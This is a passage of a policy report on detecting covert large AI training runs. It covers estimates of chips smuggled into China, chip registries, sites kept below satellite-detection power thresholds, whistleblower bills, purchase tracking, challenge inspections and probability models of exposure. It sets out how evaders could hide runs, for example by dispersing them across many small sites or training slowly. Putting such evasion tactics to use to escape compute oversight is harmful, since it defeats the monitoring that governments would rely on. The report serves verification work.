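Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips into China in 2023 (CNAS, 2023). For 2024, its researchers estimated 140,000. Part of their evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s (CNAS, 2025). CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. In April 2025, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

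These later estimates agree within their wide margins, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's projection started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

A single state that controlled all 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But the chips are spread among many buyers, most of whom probably use them for ordinary business, so a covert program could gather only some. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for an analyst than the median, because the confidence interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. That is 6.5% of the world's stock and nearly 40 times what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

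Press investigators found that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, is unexplained. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and these counts don't show where the chips are.

Nvidia's own checks had not settled the matter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously claimed that the company sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In an interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, though the company may well have the records, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways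 From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) for his answer. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that lawmakers who questioned him told reporters he had conceded for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China.

False declarations can also defeat inspections. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites a press investigation which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection put copied serial numbers on other servers. Unannounced visits and a key inside each chip would make that much harder.

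### Chips from Chinese factories

Counting chips at the factory depends on the manufacturer, or its government, cooperating. A state that makes its own chips can leave some of them out of its declaration, and foreign analysts would then have to estimate output from the factories' size and purchases.

Even a small error would matter. By Voronoi's figures, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total. If an analyst underestimated that quarter by 25%, the uncounted chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Output has grown since. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the Chip Security Act, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. It cites no source and doesn't convert the figures into H100-equivalents.

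American controls on chipmaking equipment still make it expensive for China to produce chips at the largest scale, and the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them, but thinks they could train on Chinese chips at extra cost.

China's legal imports are uncertain too. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that, according to House records, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The records don't show how many arrived, and Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

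### Why Scher and Thiergart would start with the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because they expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. They estimate that such a cluster would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, and some could house one of these clusters. The United States also has at least 100 naval reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more, so they think a state could power a dispersed run covertly, though not easily.

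They also argue that chips are closer than buildings to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work, though the share has probably fallen since. A rule that opened every data center above 5 MW to inspection would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some running a government's classified networks, and inspectors would still have to check whether each one held AI chips.

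Their remaining argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Watching fewer than 20 chip factories is much easier than watching thousands of data centers. The argument is persuasive for chips made in Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, but weaker for a state that controls its own factories.

Tracking also requires a definition of an AI chip. If developers learned to pool gaming processors for a large run, a registry of data center chips would miss them. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence services would notice anyone gathering consumer hardware on that scale.

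They nevertheless conclude that monitoring under an agreement should cover both chips and data centers. They think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where developers are less determined to evade the rules. Baker and colleagues also favor combining methods, because each fails in a different way. For example, a network tap or power meter covers only the chips it is attached to, whereas an informant may know about an undeclared site. They think a full version of any one of their six layers could verify compliance on its own, but most of the technical layers still need years of work.

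### What staying below 10 MW costs in chips

Finding buildings and counting chips reinforce each other more directly than either paper explains. A site just under the 10 MW threshold for satellite detection can hold about 6,700 H100s, so a larger run must be split across several sites to stay below it, which loses some computation. The table estimates that loss using Epoch AI's trend.

| Run in 100 days, as FLOP in one efficient cluster | H100s at one site | Sites just under 10 MW | H100s across those sites | Share of chips sold by end of 2025 |
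|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 33,000 | 8 | 50,000 | 0.25% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 167,000 | 55 | 365,000 | 1.8% |
| 10^27 | 334,000 | 130 | 860,000 | 4.3% |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 835,000 | 400 | 2.7 million | 13% |

The trend comes from experiments with at most eight copies, so the lower rows are speculative. Rahman's harsher penalty for adding sites would raise the numbers. On either estimate, avoiding satellite detection would require the developer of a very large run to acquire so many chips that even a mediocre registry should detect the acquisition. A scattered run of 10^27 FLOP would use more chips than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China, or than Huawei would make in six quarters at its late-2025 rate.

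The next table shows which method would constrain each kind of evader. The first row assumes a working registry, which doesn't yet exist.

| Evader | 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose government keeps a registry | Chips, if the registry covers nearly every server | Chips; buildings too if the run uses one site | Both |
| State that smuggles in its chips | Neither | Buildings, if the run uses one site | Buildings for one site; chips if scattered |
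| State that makes its own chips | Neither | Buildings, if the run uses one site | Buildings for one site; factory output if scattered |

Both methods work less well against a slower run. Over 740 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fit at one site below the satellite threshold. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 72,000 chips at 11 such sites, or 0.36% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. A company could hide that many chips only if the registry were poor, but a state could hide them within the uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled.

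## Insiders, money and inspections, and how to combine the evidence

A developer who hides a run from satellites and keeps its chips out of a registry still needs money, and people to buy, install and repair the hardware and manage the training. Any of those people could reveal the run. This evidence doesn't depend on a site's power use, so it can expose sites far too small for satellites to reveal. It works best against companies in countries with independent courts, and much less well against a state that controls its own staff.

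### Insiders

Whistleblower programs protect insiders who report violations, and some also pay them. The best-known program is that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. A 2010 law entitles its informants to 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million, a fifth of the total.

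Rahman rates the effectiveness of such programs as high against private evaders but low against states. A program run by one country can't easily reach people inside another state's secret project. Wasil and colleagues add that a state might physically or digitally prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a partial solution. Inspectors could look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts even if nobody confessed.

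Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start with little preparation because they need no new technology. They say it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

Intelligence services can recruit informants and intercept communications without the other state's permission, as they did in investigating Iran's uranium plants. However, other governments will find the results hard to check, particularly when an agency withholds details to protect its source.

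### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would apply the SEC's whistleblower model to chip smuggling by letting the Commerce Department pay informants 10–30% of the fines it collects for export violations. Foreigners could qualify, and informants could report anonymously, though the department could ask for their names before paying. Employees who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

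The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. According to the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, a House committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, the Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent on 20 May, and the Senate bill was waiting in the House a few days later. The full House does not appear to have voted on either bill.

Lawmakers have been trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defense bill. Neither The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) nor The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists the whistleblower bill among them. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

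Even if it passes, the bill would cover only export violations. It would not apply to a company that trained a secret model on chips it had bought legally in the United States, and Rahman recommends a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. The reward also depends on someone paying a fine, so a technician in a foreign state's secret program would receive nothing unless American officials could fine someone involved, such as the dealer who supplied the chips.

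The department could also take up to 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible before opening a formal investigation. By then, a 100-day run could be more than half finished.

A separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover reports of security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal AI law and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. No federal law now limits the size of a training run, so an insider who reported a secret one would probably have to argue that the run was dangerous.

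### Purchases and payments

Banks in the United States already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and governments could also require them to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues describe a report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They also suggest copying the State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks buyers of American defense equipment before and after shipment.

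Rahman thinks investigators would easily detect a private company in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars on hidden hardware. Recent smuggling cases suggest it may be harder. Asianet Newsable reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* relays a claim by the bill's sponsor that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million, which is more than the $91 million of hardware in Rahman's 101-site network. These buyers left evidence, but many of the chips may have arrived before anyone investigated it.

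Smaller purchases are harder to spot. Each site in Rahman's 34-site network needs about $900,000 of hardware, which a university or a medium-sized company might buy. An investigator would have to connect the purchases through a shared owner, bank account, supplier or delivery address, and shell companies can obscure those links.

These investigations can take longer than a training run. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads the case. Megaspeed denies the allegation. The investigation has already lasted about as long as the 740 days that Rahman allows a patient evader.

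A state can also keep its own banks and customs officers from sharing information. Foreign analysts would then see mainly imports and would miss chips the state made itself or had owned for years.

### Challenge inspections

Rahman cites New START's 18 inspections a year as a precedent for challenge inspections, but that treaty's inspectors visited nuclear bases that the United States and Russia had declared. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

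At 18 visits a year, inspectors could make about 36 during a 740-day run. Suppose they chose at random from a list of suspected places that included every site in the network:

| Places on the list | Chance of visiting at least one of 34 sites | Chance of visiting at least one of 625 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% | 90% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2% |

A list of possible 16-chip sites would probably be closer to a million, because so many ordinary businesses have similar electricity use. Inspectors therefore need a tip, a purchase record or some other lead to shorten it.

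Baker and colleagues point out that if the host state refuses a visit, other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. A refusal is weaker evidence at a military base, where a state has other secrets to protect.

Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites in a network at the same time. Some training methods allow a run to continue after losing several sites, so closing one may not stop it. Visiting one site at a time would also warn the operators of the others.

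### How exposure grows with the number of sites

Splitting a run among many sites makes each one harder to detect but involves more people, because every extra site needs a landlord, a delivery, an installer and occasional repairs. A run at one site might need only a small team in a secure building. Rahman compares a dispersed network to an attack surface that grows with each added site.

If each of n sites has the same chance p of exposure during the run, independently of the others, then:

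chance that someone exposes at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for AI sites. The table uses three assumed values.

| Chance of exposure per site | 34 sites | 101 sites | 625 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 16% | 40% | 96% |
| 2% | 50% | 87% | Over 99% |

If each site had a 0.5% chance of being detected, a developer could probably hide 34 sites but not 625. At 0.1%, even 625 sites would have about an even chance of staying hidden.

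The formula assumes that a leak at one site is unrelated to leaks elsewhere. But the same organization recruits the staff, chooses the suppliers and sets the security rules, so the sites are likely to be all well protected or all badly protected. The next table keeps the average chance of a leak at 0.5% per site but treats the quality of the developer's security as uncertain.

| Security across the whole network | 34 sites | 625 sites | Average number of the 625 exposed, if any are |
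|---|---|---|---|
| Independent leaks, 0.5% per site | 16% | 96% | 3 |
| Equal chances of 0.1% and 0.9% per site | 15% | 73% | 4 |
| 90% chance of 0.05% per site, 10% chance of 4.55% | 9% | 34% | 9 |

The bottom row might describe a state that usually controls its staff well but occasionally fails badly. The chance of exposing a 625-site network falls from 96% to 34%, but the expected number of exposed sites is the same in every row because investigators find more sites when security does fail.

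A shared headquarters creates a different kind of dependence, because one leak there could reveal everything. If the central team has a 10% chance of exposure, the total chance rises from 16% to 24% for 34 sites but barely changes for 625 sites.

### What one exposed site proves

Finding one 16-chip site proves little, since its owner can deny any link to other sites. Investigators would have to establish that link, for example through network logs, invoices or a technician who worked at several sites.

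The model could provide better evidence. DiLoCo sites hold identical weights after each exchange, so two distant sites with the same unpublished model probably trained it together or copied it from the same source. A single copy is weaker evidence, because the owner could claim to have obtained it from someone else.

Rahman and MIRI both think inspecting one site might reveal the rest of the network. If it didn't, and investigators needed two independent discoveries to make a case, their chances would be lower. If each site independently had a 0.5% chance of being exposed, the chance of finding at least two would be 82% for the 625-site network and only 1% for the 34-site network.

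### How long a covert project might stay secret

MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep a dispersed run secret, but doesn't estimate how long the secret would last. It assumes that governments locate a very large share of existing chips when the agreement begins, offer rewards and legal protection to informants, and conduct challenge inspections. It also assumes far more sites than Rahman's simulation requires, so MIRI's confidence shouldn't extend to smaller runs.

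Rahman doesn't estimate it either. If the 0.5% assumption is spread evenly over 740 days, a 625-site network would reach a 50% chance of exposure after about five and a half months, and a 34-site network after about eight years.

The same calculation gives 280 years for a single site, which is absurd because it leaves out the central team, the suppliers and any intelligence service that is already suspicious. Natanz and Fordow, which stayed secret from the public for one to three years, may be a better guide for a large state project, though we can only count projects that were exposed.

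The simple model also suggests that hurrying wouldn't help the evader. Training in a quarter of the time takes at least four times as many sites, so total site-days, and therefore exposure, don't fall. Purchases and installation add further risk to the faster run because they happen once per site, however long the site operates. This supports Rahman's expectation that some evaders would train slowly, although a slow run gives investigators more time to stop it.

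### Combining weak evidence

An analyst is more likely to have several weak signs than one conclusive one. The usual way to combine them is to ask how much more likely each sign would be if a covert run existed:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each piece

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if there is a covert run, divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't. Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent of each other both when there is a covert run and when there isn't.

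Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a particular company is hiding a run. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Chance if there is a covert run | Chance if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a covert run, given only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linked shell company bought servers that nobody can locate | 40% | 10% | 4 | 8% |
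| A thermal image shows steady heat at a supposedly empty warehouse | 30% | 10% | 3 | 6% |
| A former contractor describes installing secret server racks | 10% | 2% | 5 | 9% |

None of these signs alone raises the probability above 10%. Together they multiply the odds by 60 and raise the probability to 55%, which would justify an inspection but not an accusation.

But the signs may share an innocent explanation. A secretive trading firm might buy servers through a shell company and run them in a warehouse. Once the analyst knows about the purchase, the heat is less surprising, and its likelihood ratio might fall from 3 to 1.5. The combined probability would then be 38%.

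Counting one source several times causes a much larger error. Suppose a newspaper repeats the contractor's story, and a foreign intelligence agency then writes an assessment based on the newspaper. An analyst who treats these as three independent reports multiplies the odds by 125 instead of 5, and gets 97% instead of 55%. An analyst can avoid this by tracing each report back to whoever first observed something, though this can be difficult when agencies protect their sources. The exiles who announced Natanz, for example, may have been repeating what someone in an intelligence service had told them.

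Using one sign to find another needn't be double counting. If the contractor's tip leads the analyst to order the thermal image, the heat it shows is still new evidence. But a person who knows about the tip may interpret an ambiguous image to fit the tip, so someone who hasn't heard it should examine the image first.

The absence of leaks is also evidence. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is running a 625-site network, and nobody exposes any site during the 740 days. If each site independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking in that time, the probability falls to about 1%. Under the assumptions for a state that usually controls its staff well, it falls only to 14%. For a 34-site network, it would fall only to 17%, even if leaks were independent.
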